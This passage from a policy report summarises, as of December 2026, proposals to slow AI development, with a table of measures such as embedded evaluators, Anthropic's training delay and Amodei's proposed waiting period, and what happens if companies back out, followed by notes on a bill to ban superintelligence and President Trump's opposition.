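In early December 2026, none of the proposals to slow AI development had legal force:

| Step | Status | What happens if a company backs out |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed; voluntary at first | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies | No penalty; no limit on speed |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic and promised by OpenAI | Possible damage to reputation |
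| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Decided by Anthropic, which calls them experiments | Possible damage to reputation |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposed; no figures agreed | Nothing |
| Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Outline for a federal law | Legal penalties, if Congress passed it |

Existing laws regulate what developers disclose but not how fast they develop AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a warning that companies may meet a legal requirement without changing what they do.

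Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A law to slow AI development or ban superintelligence would normally need the signature of President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".
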